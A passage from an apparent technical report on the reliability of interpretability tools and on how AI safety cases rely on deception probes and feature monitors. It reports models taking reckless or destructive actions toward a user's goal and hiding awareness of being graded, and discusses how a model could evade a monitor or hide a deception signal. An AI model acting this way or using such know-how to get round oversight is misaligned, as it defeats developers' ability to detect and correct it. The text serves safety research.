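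TransformerLens' issue tracker has a label for such problems, "implementation-inaccuracy". A copy of the tracker at Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* shows the label on a user's report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did not work. The same user later supplied a fix.

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the usual causes of a mismatch, from most to least frequent. The table gives those involving newer designs. Its last column follows from how the models compute their outputs.

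| Error | Models affected | Could a one-token prompt reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong RoPE base or scaling | RoPE models | No |
| Wrong number of KV heads | GQA models | Yes |
| Missing scaling of token vectors | Gemma | Yes |
| Missing offset in RMSNorm weights | Gemma | Yes |
| Missing cap on final logits | Gemma 2 | Yes |
| Missing cap on attention scores | Gemma 2 | No |
| Gated MLP set up as an ordinary one | Gated models | Yes |

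When a prompt has only one token, an ordinary softmax gives that token a weight of exactly one, whatever its score, so errors in the scores have no effect. The guide recommends starting with one token and moving on to longer prompts. But its sample code for comparing two versions of a model uses only a start-of-text token, so it can't reveal the most frequent error on the guide's list.

### Correct numbers under misleading names

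In GPT-2, TransformerLens' `hook_pre` returns the number that enters GELU, which fully determines a neuron's activation. In a gated model, `hook_pre` returns the gate signal and `hook_post` returns the product of the two signals, according to TransformerLens' *gated_mlp module* page. Code that ranks examples by `hook_pre` therefore still runs on Llama 3, but it ranks them by the gate signal alone.

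In version 3.0, these inner hooks also work only in a compatibility mode. By default the software runs the whole MLP as one step, so a function attached to the product never runs. Unless the software raises an error, trying to ablate a neuron this way would change nothing, and a researcher could conclude that the neuron doesn't matter.

NNsight-style access has a related limit, which Lloyd describes in a forum comment about the editing method ROME. ROME needs the product of the two signals, but no module outputs it. Researchers can reach it in Llama only because the next matrix happens to be a separate module, whose input they can read. If a developer wrote the same calculation without that separate module, researchers could not reach the product.

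The same hook name can also refer to different places in different architectures. In OLMo 2, several hooks for a layer's input read the residual stream after attention instead, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. A loop that collects "the attention input" from Llama and OLMo 2 would return vectors of the right shape from two different points in the block.

Version 3.0 also stopped automatically folding the normalization weights, $\gamma$, into the next layer when loading a model. Researchers now need one extra call to fold them, as the TransformerLens migration guide shows. Old attribution code still runs without that call, but it leaves out $\gamma$. Suppose a component writes $(1, 1)$, the unembedding vector is $(1, -1)$ and $\gamma$ is $(2, 0.5)$. The component's contribution, before division by the scale, is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, but the old code now returns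 zero.

In GQA models, an option added in version 2.6.0 gives every query head its own copy of the shared keys and values. A researcher can then change the keys for one query head without affecting the others, which is impossible in the original model. To check whether the option is on, a researcher can change a single key head and count the attention patterns that change. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six should change if the option is off and one if it is on.

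Attention patterns may be unavailable because fast attention kernels such as Flash Attention work through the scores in blocks and never store the full table. Dumas' library can return the table only with a slower implementation called eager attention. The library finds the table by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, so renaming that variable could break the lookup.

Updates to the reference code caused the best-documented silent failure. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers have returned a tensor (an array of activations) instead of a tuple containing one. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. He doesn't describe the bugs, but one could arise in code written for the old format, which takes the first item of the output. That item used to be the activations for every prompt in a batch, but now it is the activations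 for the first prompt only. A steering experiment on eight prompts would then steer only one of them, and the average effect would shrink to an eighth of its former size. A test on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the bug.

nnterp caught the change on the day it happened because it tests every model when loading it. The tests check the shapes of the outputs, whether attention weights sum to one, whether interventions change the output, and whether skipping layers preserves causality. They are useful but weak. Attention weights sum to one even with the wrong rotary base, and steering one prompt out of eight does change the output. In DeepSeek-V4, whose attention weights needn't sum to one, a correct hook would fail the second test.

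### Matching the reference output

The easiest check is to run the library's model and the reference on the same text and compare logits. According to TransformerLens' debugging guide, the largest difference is normally below 0.00005 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with eager attention, and 0.0001 or more is suspicious. For the less precise bfloat16 format, differences up to 0.01 can be noise.

Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic distinguishes bugs from rounding errors. Rounding errors shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while the error from a wrong rotary base stays the same. If the library has centered the unembedding matrix, researchers should compare log-probabilities rather than logits, because centering shifts all logits equally, as TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* documentation explains. On Gemma 2, where the logit cap makes centering unsafe, a mismatch in log-probabilities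 could reveal that the library centered the matrix anyway.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this check because a rounding error can make the router choose another expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the logit error of Mixtral in half precision. A figure for the whole model can hide much larger errors on a few tokens, so it helps to compare the selected experts too.

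Comparing outputs with the reference model's reveals missing scales, wrong head counts and badly folded weights. It misses errors shared with the reference, like the one in Gemma 2 9B, and errors that appear only on texts longer than those tested. The comparison is much less informative for libraries that attach to the original code, because they run the reference model itself and the outputs match even if every hook has the wrong name.

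### Sums and interventions with known results

A hook can be tested by checking that its values add up. The TransformerLens documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists one hook under two old names, `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. In GPT-2 these are different vectors, since `hook_attn_out` is the attention layer's output and `hook_resid_mid` is the residual stream after that output is added. The mistake may be only in the documentation, but subtracting the block's input from `hook_resid_mid` and comparing the result with `hook_attn_out` would show whether the code is also wrong.

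The same idea applies to the whole model, where the outputs of all components should add up to the final residual stream. After the error on OLMo-3, in which the parts added up to three times the whole, Reblitz-Richardson began requiring a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 instead of only a minimum. Comparing the full vectors is stricter, because the ratio checks only one direction. But even an exact sum would not reveal that the software had swapped the labels of two heads.

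Interventions with known results can catch swapped labels and many other errors. Replacing an activation with itself must leave the output unchanged. In GPT-2 or Llama, copying the residual stream at one layer, at every position, from prompt A's run into prompt B's run must produce exactly A's output, because later layers have no other source of information. This test should fail in the smallest Gemma 4 models, where later layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones. A failure can therefore reveal either a bug or a path through the model that the researcher didn't know about. To check head labels, one can zero a head's slice of $W_O$ in the reference weights and confirm that ablating that head through the library gives the same output.

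Researchers can also test a method by inserting the effect it is meant to measure. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) estimates how much of the change between two layers is a rotation. Inserting a known rotation between two layers raised the estimate to 1.00, as it should. This shows that the method detects a pure rotation. Inserting weaker rotations would measure how well it detects them when they are mixed with other changes, which this test does not show.

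### A positive control that failed

Software can compute the right quantity and still be unable to detect what a researcher is looking for. A positive control checks for this by applying the measurement to something known to be present. A null baseline gives the scores expected by chance.

Reblitz-Richardson used both on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The measurement was the fraction of a direction $v$ that lies within a subspace,

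$$f(v) = \frac{\lVert P v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. The score is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside and 0 if it is perpendicular. The subspace came from three moral directions, each the average difference between activations on moral and neutral texts from one dataset. For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out one moral direction at a time and projected it onto the span of the others, which should give a high score. For the null, the study drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's real activations and took the 95th percentile of their scores.

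At the decision token, a formatting token just before the model's reply, the known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null of 0.557. The measurement couldn't distinguish moral directions from random ones there, so a low score for another direction would not be evidence that it was unrelated to the moral subspace, although it would have looked like good evidence without the control.

The problem was that activations at this token vary in few dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their covariance, the participation ratio

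$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

estimates how many dimensions they use. Four equal eigenvalues give 4, and one large eigenvalue with the rest near zero gives about 1. At the decision token the ratio was 14.7. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions has, on average, $3/14.7$ of its squared length in a three-dimensional subspace, so its typical score is about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$. The moral directions therefore scored about the same as typical random ones. The paper describes them as scoring below random directions, which overstates the result, because 0.557 is the 95th percentile and not the average.

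An unmatched null would have led to the opposite mistake. Random directions drawn uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream would typically score $\sqrt{3/4096}$, or about 0.027, which would make 0.40 look like a clear detection.

More data would not have helped, but measuring at the tokens of the request could, since the participation ratio there was between 40 and 63. Reblitz-Richardson now records the ratio at every position and compares it with the value after shuffling each dimension separately, which keeps the variances but destroys the correlations. At the decision tokens of all four models in the study, the ratio was only 4% to 8% of the shuffled value. An earlier rule rejected any position with a ratio below 30, but that threshold depends too much on sample size, since 64 examples can't give a ratio above 63.

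A null that works on one model can fail on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance in the residual stream, so nearly every random direction drawn with the same covariance pointed along it. The null was 0.26 on OLMo-3 but 0.92 on Qwen, leaving almost no room above it for a real effect. Rescaling every dimension to equal variance raised Qwen's participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. Another repair was to remove the dominant dimensions, but for one comparison the two repairs led to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson treats such a disagreement as a reason to measure at a different position rather than choose between the repairs.

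Interventions also need matched controls, and matching the number of dimensions isn't enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a chosen subspace at three layers during training. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had 0.7% as much effect. But the chosen subspace carried a much larger share of the activations than a random one would, so the comparison can't show whether removing any subspace with a similarly large share would have had the same effect. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a control matched for this share.

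### Agreement between methods

Two methods that agree are stronger evidence than one if they could have failed independently. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKit, which offers thirteen circuit-finding algorithms. Three of the six best-tested algorithms multiply a difference in activations by a gradient, so all three could miss the same switch between experts. Agreement with a fourth, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, would be stronger evidence. But every method in the toolkit loads models through TransformerLens 2.18, so an error there would affect all of them.

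The remaining seven algorithms have been validated only on GPT-2 with the "Mary and John" task. Even one of the best-tested six relies on approximations for newer designs. It divides each activation into a relevant part $r$ and an irrelevant part $i$, but a gated neuron multiplies two signals:

$$(g_r + g_i)(u_r + u_i) = g_r u_r + g_i u_i + g_r u_i + g_i u_r.$$

The last two terms mix relevant and irrelevant parts, so the software needs a convention for dividing them. Seth and colleagues document this convention and the method's handling of RoPE as approximations.

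Agreement can also come from the way software breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in proofs. The ten highest-scoring heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between equal scores, but far less when ties were broken at random.

Tie-breaking can make two models appear to share important heads when they share none. Suppose only four heads in each model have a nonzero score, and the two sets don't overlap. A list of the top ten must then include six heads that score zero. Software that takes tied heads in numerical order could pick the same six for both models, so the lists would share six of their ten heads. Repeating the comparison with random tie-breaking can reveal this error and takes almost no extra computation.

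Two methods can disagree even when neither is faulty. The severing and knockout tests on Qwen2.5 pointed to different components partly because they changed different things. Before looking for a bug, researchers should check that both methods intervene on the same activations, replace them with the same values and measure the same output.

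## How safety cases use interpretability evidence

A positive control shows whether a measurement can detect what a researcher is looking for. A developer who cites that measurement as a reason to release a model also has to explain, in a safety case, what conclusion it supports and what could make that conclusion wrong.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, health services and others have since adopted them. In a safety case, a claim is what the developer wants others to accept, evidence is what the developer observed, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason why any of these may fail.

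Suppose a company claims that its coding model won't get a deliberate security hole past human review. The evidence is a test in which a probe flagged 97 of 100 pieces of code where researchers had made the model plant a hole. The argument is that the probe runs whenever the model writes code, and that engineers inspect everything it flags and find any hole there. One defeater is that the test used the previous model. This challenges the step from the test to the claim, not the test result, and the company can remove it by repeating the test on the current model. If an engineer finds an unflagged hole in released code, that discovery is a defeater that contradicts the claim itself.

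Feakins and colleagues criticize a published sketch of an AI safety case for supporting the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The same mistake is easy to make with interpretability, because "the deception probe found nothing" sounds like "the model is not deceptive". They also object that AI developers rely mainly on tests run around the time of release. They write that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. The same objection applies to a probe trained on a finished model.

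### Anthropic's sketch from 2024

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, includes a sketch of how a safety case could rest mostly on interpretability evidence. ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. The sketch assumes that such a model might try to sabotage the company or its safety tests.

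The developer first uses SAEs or a similar method to find features that represent deception, harmful intent and similar concepts, then monitors those features during deployment. The central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organization or undermine oversight without triggering the monitor and a close analysis of the session. If a "feature of high concern" activates more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

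Much of the evidence would come from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If ablating a feature stops the bad behavior, the feature counts as necessary for that behavior. A red team would try to build a model organism whose misbehavior the monitor fails to detect. Researchers would also steer features to check whether the model acts differently when its internal state indicates that it is not being tested.

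The argument needs at least these premises:

1. The SAE has a feature for each dangerous intention.
2. The model can't carry out sabotage without activating one of those features.
3. The features almost never activate during harmless use.
4. The model organisms resemble a model that became misaligned without anyone intending it.
5. The model can't control its own activations to avoid the monitor.
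6. Staff recognize sabotage in a flagged session and stop it in time.

The sketch acknowledges that the fifth premise still needs a justification. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* pointed out that the argument relies on the sixth premise, which is unstated.

The first premise is doubtful even without a change in architecture. Goldowsky-Dill points out in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* that an SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and a feature of high concern should almost never occur in normal use. The developer could look for the feature in the model before safety training, in transcripts of harmful behavior that the model didn't write, or by steering the model into misbehaving. All three methods assume that the feature works the same way when the model chooses to misbehave. Grosse replied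 that finding such features was an open problem and suggested that a combination of features might work better, such as an alarm that requires a "harmful plan" feature to be active and a "this is a fictional character" feature to be inactive.

Ablation gives weak support for the second premise. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that ablation shows a feature mattered in one model organism, not that every route to sabotage uses it. Newer architectures can make this problem worse, for instance if a mixture-of-experts model can compensate for the missing feature by selecting other experts.

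The third premise is stricter than it looks. If a feature activates by mistake in one session in a million and the model handles ten million sessions, the developer gets about ten false alarms, which is more than a handful.

The sketch includes only three hypothetical model organisms. A critic in the same discussion guessed that a monitor that succeeded on all three would still have roughly a one in three chance of failing completely in deployment. Even a monitor that fails on half of all models would pass three independent tests one time in eight.

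Another commenter was more favorable. If one feature proved necessary for misbehavior across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers had found it with very little tuning on those cases, this commenter would be more than 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt in deployment. If catching an attempt also yielded convincing proof of guilt and led to a shutdown, the risk would fall at least fivefold. But the commenter thought it unlikely that anyone would find such a feature. Grosse himself concluded that none of his three sketches fully succeeds, including the two that rely on other kinds of evidence.

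### Detection, removal and debate

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment. For detection, a developer needs a red team or other evidence to show that the detector is accurate. Removal seems to need a stronger premise, that the developer removed the cause of the behavior and not just one route to it. ROME edits have succeeded at layers that causal tracing hadn't picked out, so a successful edit may not show that the developer found the cause.

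*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage work inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument requires that the agent has become good at debating, that good debating implies mostly honest answers, that the agent stays honest during deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. None of these premises is about weights or activations, so replacing attention layers with recurrent ones wouldn't by itself invalidate the case. Using a probe as extra evidence of honesty would make the case depend partly on the architecture.

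### What Anthropic has reported about its own models

A report on a real model can't assume that a reliable deception feature exists, as a hypothetical sketch can. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The evaluation organization METR reviewed the report independently. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the analysis took six months and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Working with real deployments also revealed important constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

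By April 2026 Anthropic was using several interpretability tools before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes white-box analyses, which examine the model's internals, of cover-ups and evaluation awareness (whether the model suspects it is being tested). *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes two of the tools. Emotion vectors come from comparing the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions. An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary language.

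Anthropic tested the emotion vectors on Mythos Preview itself. Steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering toward negative ones reduced them. The vectors therefore affect this model's behavior, but not in the direction their names might suggest. A monitor that treated positive emotion as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

The verbalizer's descriptions need other checks because they can be fabricated. Anthropic built the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it should at least suit the model's architecture. The company treated consistent mentions of a concept at many positions as solid evidence. But a verbalizer that is wrong about a text could make the same mistake at every position in it, so researchers still need to test it on texts where they already know what the model represents.

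*Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the same online summary, reports that white-box methods indicated evaluation awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. It suggests that behavior in the other 71% is a more reliable guide to how the model acts in real use. How much more reliable depends on how many cases the methods missed. If they caught 80% of the aware cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 36%, and the model would still have suspected a test in about one in ten of the scenarios they didn't flag.

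Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview against awareness of testing and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its misalignment rates stayed below those of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This is reassuring if the steering removed the model's awareness. If some awareness remained, the model might behave worse in real use than these results suggest.

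Behavioral tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, showed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model knew at the time that these actions were transgressive. This counts as knowledge only if the tools can distinguish a model judging its own action from one merely representing the idea of wrongdoing, perhaps because the prompt mentions it.

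A related finding comes from coding environments where the model had strong opportunities to exploit the grader. About 24% of training episodes there contained signs that the model knew it was being graded, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card. The model almost never put this into words, so the finding would have been hard to get from outputs. The awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

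A safety case can also rely on a risk conclusion about an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does this in part by comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. A change of architecture between the two models hardly matters if the finding about alignment properties comes from behavioral tests, but if it comes from probes or SAEs, those tools must be equally sensitive on both models. To evaluate the comparison, outsiders would also need to know whether the architecture changed.

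The premise about Fable 5's class of models then weakened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Any argument that relied on the older rating should account for that uncertainty.

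The same card puts its white-box analyses in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Its summary of alignment findings cites behavioral audits, monitoring of internal use and external testing, but no white-box results. Interpretability therefore served mainly as a check on conclusions drawn from behavior, while the change in the risk rating came from behavioral evidence.

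Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2's card again has a white-box section and that the rating remained low. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, tentatively agrees with the rating but describes such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes". This is all one company's practice, and other developers may give white-box evidence more or less weight.

### "The probe found no deception, so the model wasn't deceiving"

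Suppose a developer trains a deception probe, runs it during deployment and gets no alarm. To conclude that the model wasn't deceiving anyone, and so did no serious harm, the developer needs all the premises in this table.

| Premise | Depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The software reads activations from the same place as during the probe's training | Architecture | A hook name refers to a different point in the block, as in OLMo 2 |
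| Those activations would carry a sign of deception | Architecture | The sign is in another residual stream or a recurrent state |
| The probe's direction stands for deception in this model | Training | The new model uses different coordinates |
| The labelled examples resemble the deception that matters | Training | The examples are lies told on request, but the model deceives on its own initiative |
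| The model doesn't hide the sign | Training | Training rewarded the model for keeping the probe's score low |
| A low score means that deception is unlikely | Both | Activations have a different scale, so the old threshold is too high |
| The probe ran on everything relevant | Neither | The developer monitored the public chatbot but not agents inside the company |
| Serious harm would involve deception | Neither | The model does something reckless in plain view |

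A new architecture normally comes with a new training run, so it puts the first six premises in doubt. Retraining the same architecture leaves the first two mostly intact. The second premise depends on which vector the developer chooses and what else the model can use to carry information, even though a probe needs only one vector per token.

The last premise matters even if the probe is perfect. Mythos 5's reckless actions served a user's goal, and a model could take such actions without misleading anyone. A safety case against sabotage therefore needs a separate argument about harm that doesn't involve deception.

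A small calculation shows how much a possible silent failure matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is deceiving before anyone looks at the probe, $m_0$ the share of deception that a working probe misses, and $b$ the probability that the probe doesn't work on this architecture and never raises an alarm. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of deception after no alarm is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + 1 - p}, \qquad m = b + (1-b)\,m_0 .$$

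With $p$ at 1% and $m_0$ at 5%, a probe that is certain to work reduces the probability to 0.05%. A 10% chance that the probe doesn't work raises this to 0.15%, about three times as much. If the model deceives in every session, a working probe would eventually catch it, but monitoring more sessions doesn't help if the probe is broken, so the probability can't fall below about 0.1% however many quiet sessions the developer records.

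The developer can reduce $b$ by testing the probe on examples of deception by the new model. To show with 95% confidence that the probe misses less than 1% of cases, the developer would need it to catch about 300 independent examples in a row. Those examples have to resemble the deception that matters, and Goldowsky-Dill's question about where to find them applies to probes as much as to SAE features.

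### How much weight the evidence can bear

Neel Nanda, who helped to popularize mechanistic interpretability, argued in 2025 that it won't provide highly reliable protection against deception. He once believed the opposite, because a deceptive model can produce whatever output its developers want, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Many people still find this argument persuasive, but Nanda now thinks it relies on judging interpretability less strictly than behavioral tests. Features overlap in a model's activations, the tools still have errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily show that they didn't miss it. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or behavioral testing can reach that for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough.

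Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, because an unreliable method can be useful. He values it partly because its errors may differ from those of behavioral tests. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the two fail independently, both miss only 6%. But if a new architecture breaks the probe without anyone noticing, 20% go undetected while the safety case still gives 6%. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of using interpretability for safety.

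Those who expect more from interpretability argue that behavioral tests, however good, can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give identical answers in every test. Only examining their internals could. Fable 5's unspoken awareness of being graded is a mild version of this problem. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* named mechanistic interpretability among the research directions that most excited the company, as one part of a varied approach. Its researchers have since reported that AI agents with a tool for describing activations in words outperformed baseline methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to that model's training data.

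One of Nanda's critics suggested the most ambitious approach, which is to understand nearly all of a model and then run only the understood part, leaving out anything that might hide deception. Another researcher replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. Nanda objected that a reconstruction from SAE features could still carry information nobody had understood, for example in the exact size of each activation.

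The two sides disagree less about probes built for a narrow purpose. When a commenter mentioned a deception detector with 95% to 99% accuracy, Nanda answered that more than 99% might be possible on a well-studied model in a well-studied domain. He would be "shocked" to see probes reach that level on unfamiliar kinds of input in new generations of models. A safety case for a newly released model often depends on that kind of generalization.

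Another reply to Nanda argued that developers don't need to rule out every possible deception, only to find out whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. A probe with a known and stable error rate could show such a trend even if it missed many cases. But if the architecture changes between two models, a drop in the measured level could mean that the newer model deceives less or that the probe detects less. Developers could distinguish the two only by testing the probe again on the newer model.

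## Keeping a safety case valid after an architecture change

Retesting a probe on every new model is an obvious precaution, but the developer still has to decide which other evidence to redo and what to rely on in the meantime. The broadest argument that this problem will get worse is MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), which a small group of researchers began presenting in 2025. A "substrate" here is the environment that implements a system, including a model's architecture and the hardware it runs on. MoSSAIC describes mechanistic interpretability as a bet that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for its tools to remain relevant as capabilities grow, and that knowing this structure allows reliable predictions about safety.

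### When the substrate shifts

The scenarios range from mild to radical. In the mildest, the model's weights don't change. A developer trains a probe to detect planning, then puts the model in an agent framework with external memory. Part of the plan is now in a text file, where the probe can't detect it. In later scenarios, people invent a new architecture, AI systems design architectures that people barely understand, and finally a system modifies itself. Harm can also come from several models working on separate parts of a task, each of which looks innocent. In one experiment, attackers obtained insecure code by splitting the task between a well-guarded strong model and a weaker one, without jailbreaking either.

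A commenter on Manifund, a site for funding research projects, called MoSSAIC "good foundational work" and recommended funding it, but the evidence on architecture is more mixed than MoSSAIC's argument suggests. Its proponents describe the shifts so far as minor and say that researchers have made progress in adapting their tools. The tuned lens ran unchanged on Mamba, while a static QK table stopped describing attention once developers adopted RoPE. A safety case therefore has to identify which tools a change affects, and the claim that "tools fail when the substrate shifts" is too coarse for that.

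Their proposed remedy is also speculative. They expect moderately capable AI systems to translate a researcher's insight into a suitable formalism for each new substrate. An AI system could plausibly rederive an attribution formula for a new normalization layer in minutes. Someone would still have to check the formula on the new model, which is the difficult part for claims about deception.

### Writing the assumptions down

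A developer can start by listing each architectural assumption as a premise of the safety case. Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for this in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*. It contains a property, a description, a metric, a value, a link to the evidence and the context in which the result holds. In one example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under attack, and the context names its architecture, dataset and software version. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash of the model, so software can detect when a record belongs to different weights. An automated gate blocks any release that doesn't satisfy the safety policy.

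Zhao also defines rules for what happens to a record when the system changes. For example, a record may state that a dataset contains no personal information. After training, that yes-or-no property becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract memorized data. A similar rule for interpretability could turn "the probe misses under 1% of cases" into "untested" whenever the architecture field changes.

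Such records would have revealed some of the known failures. The attribution study on OLMo-3 assumed that each layer adds its output to the residual stream unchanged, and anyone comparing that assumption with the model's design would have seen the conflict. Recording the software version would have flagged the changed output format in Transformers 4.54. But the records would not have revealed the scaling error in Gemma 2 9B, because the architecture was right and a number in the configuration file was wrong. Researchers also can't list an assumption they haven't noticed. The records therefore need to be supplemented with numerical checks, which can reveal errors nobody anticipated.

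### Naming the changes that void evidence

A developer can also decide in advance which changes invalidate which evidence. Otherwise, people who want to release the model may be the ones judging whether a change matters.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes examples of how to classify aircraft design changes, but it updates them slowly. According to FAA (2026), an advisory committee asked for more time to work on the examples in December 2024 and recommended updating them in July 2026. By contrast, Moonshot AI replaced a quarter of Kimi K3's attention layers in a little over three months. A similar list of AI architecture changes would soon be incomplete, so the safer default is to assume that an unlisted change voids the safety case's evidence until someone shows otherwise.

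Not every change to the weights should invalidate the safety case, because developers would then have to start again after each round of fine-tuning. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B still worked on a chat model fine-tuned from it, so a quick retest is probably enough after light fine-tuning, but a new architecture calls for full revalidation.

Company frameworks mostly use triggers other than architecture changes. According to UK AISI, they typically set conditions based on a system's capabilities and the safety measures around it. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for instance, required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering architecture changes. It requires signatories to update a model's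 report if they have reason to believe that the justification for accepting its risks has been seriously undermined. It also treats architecture as relevant when a developer argues that a new model is at least as safe as an older one, but it doesn't make an architecture change an automatic trigger.

If developers reassess safety only when capabilities increase, they might reuse the old model's safety case for a cheaper model with the same capabilities but a different design. This matters little for a new flagship model, which they will assess anyway because it is more capable. However, even a full reassessment may repeat only the tests for dangerous capabilities, without checking whether the probes still work.

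### What aviation requires of its tools

Aircraft software developers also rely on clean results from tools as evidence. For example, a code checker that finds no violations can replace a manual review. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, developers must qualify such a tool under the DO-330 standard if nobody verifies its output.

According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, the requirements for a tool depend on what its mistakes could do. They are strictest for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A tool that can only miss errors has the lightest requirements, unless the developer also uses its results to skip checks on things the tool didn't examine directly. For the two most critical classes of software, skipping those checks raises the required level, and someone must document all of the tool's functions and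 verify it against its requirements.

By analogy, a deception probe needs only light qualification if the developer runs all the usual behavioral tests anyway, but stricter qualification if the developer cancels a red-team exercise because the probe flagged nothing. Under ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, qualification also depends on how likely someone is to notice a tool's mistake, and a silent failure is unlikely to be noticed.

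Qualification covers a tool only in a stated operational environment, and users must test it there themselves. Pothon mentions a workstation upgrade as a change that requires renewing the qualification. A probe's environment is the model itself, so a new architecture is a far bigger change. The qualification procedure can stay the same, however. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* lets companies keep using established tool-qualification processes from an older standard on new projects, subject to conditions. An AI developer could similarly keep one procedure for validating probes and rerun it on each new architecture.

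Under DO-330, a tool's requirements should also list its failure modes and define how it responds to each, to prevent wrong outputs. A probe could likewise return an error instead of a score when the average length or participation ratio of the activations differs too much from that of its calibration data. This would reveal some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Approval isn't the end of the process either. In Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, the authors link claims in a safety case to indicators that engineers track during operation. An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an amount of exposure. For a system that steers taxiing aircraft with the help of a neural network, one indicator is

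$$\text{sideways runway overruns} \le 1 \quad \text{in } 10^6 \text{ taxi operations}.$$

One concern is practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety margins, nothing bad happens, and everyone becomes more confident while the risk grows. A developer who reuses a monitor over several generations of models faces a similar problem, because a broken monitor and a well-behaved model both produce no alarms. Indicators also need a lot of exposure to be informative. If overruns happened at twice the target rate, the overrun indicator would still stay within its threshold about 41% of the time.

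The aviation analogy fails when someone has to judge whether the tool was right. People can see an aircraft leave the runway, and an engineer can test a code checker on a program written to break a rule. For most claims about a model's internals, nobody knows the correct answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations of behavior, which researchers can't check directly because they usually don't know the true causes.

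### Testing tools on planted behaviors

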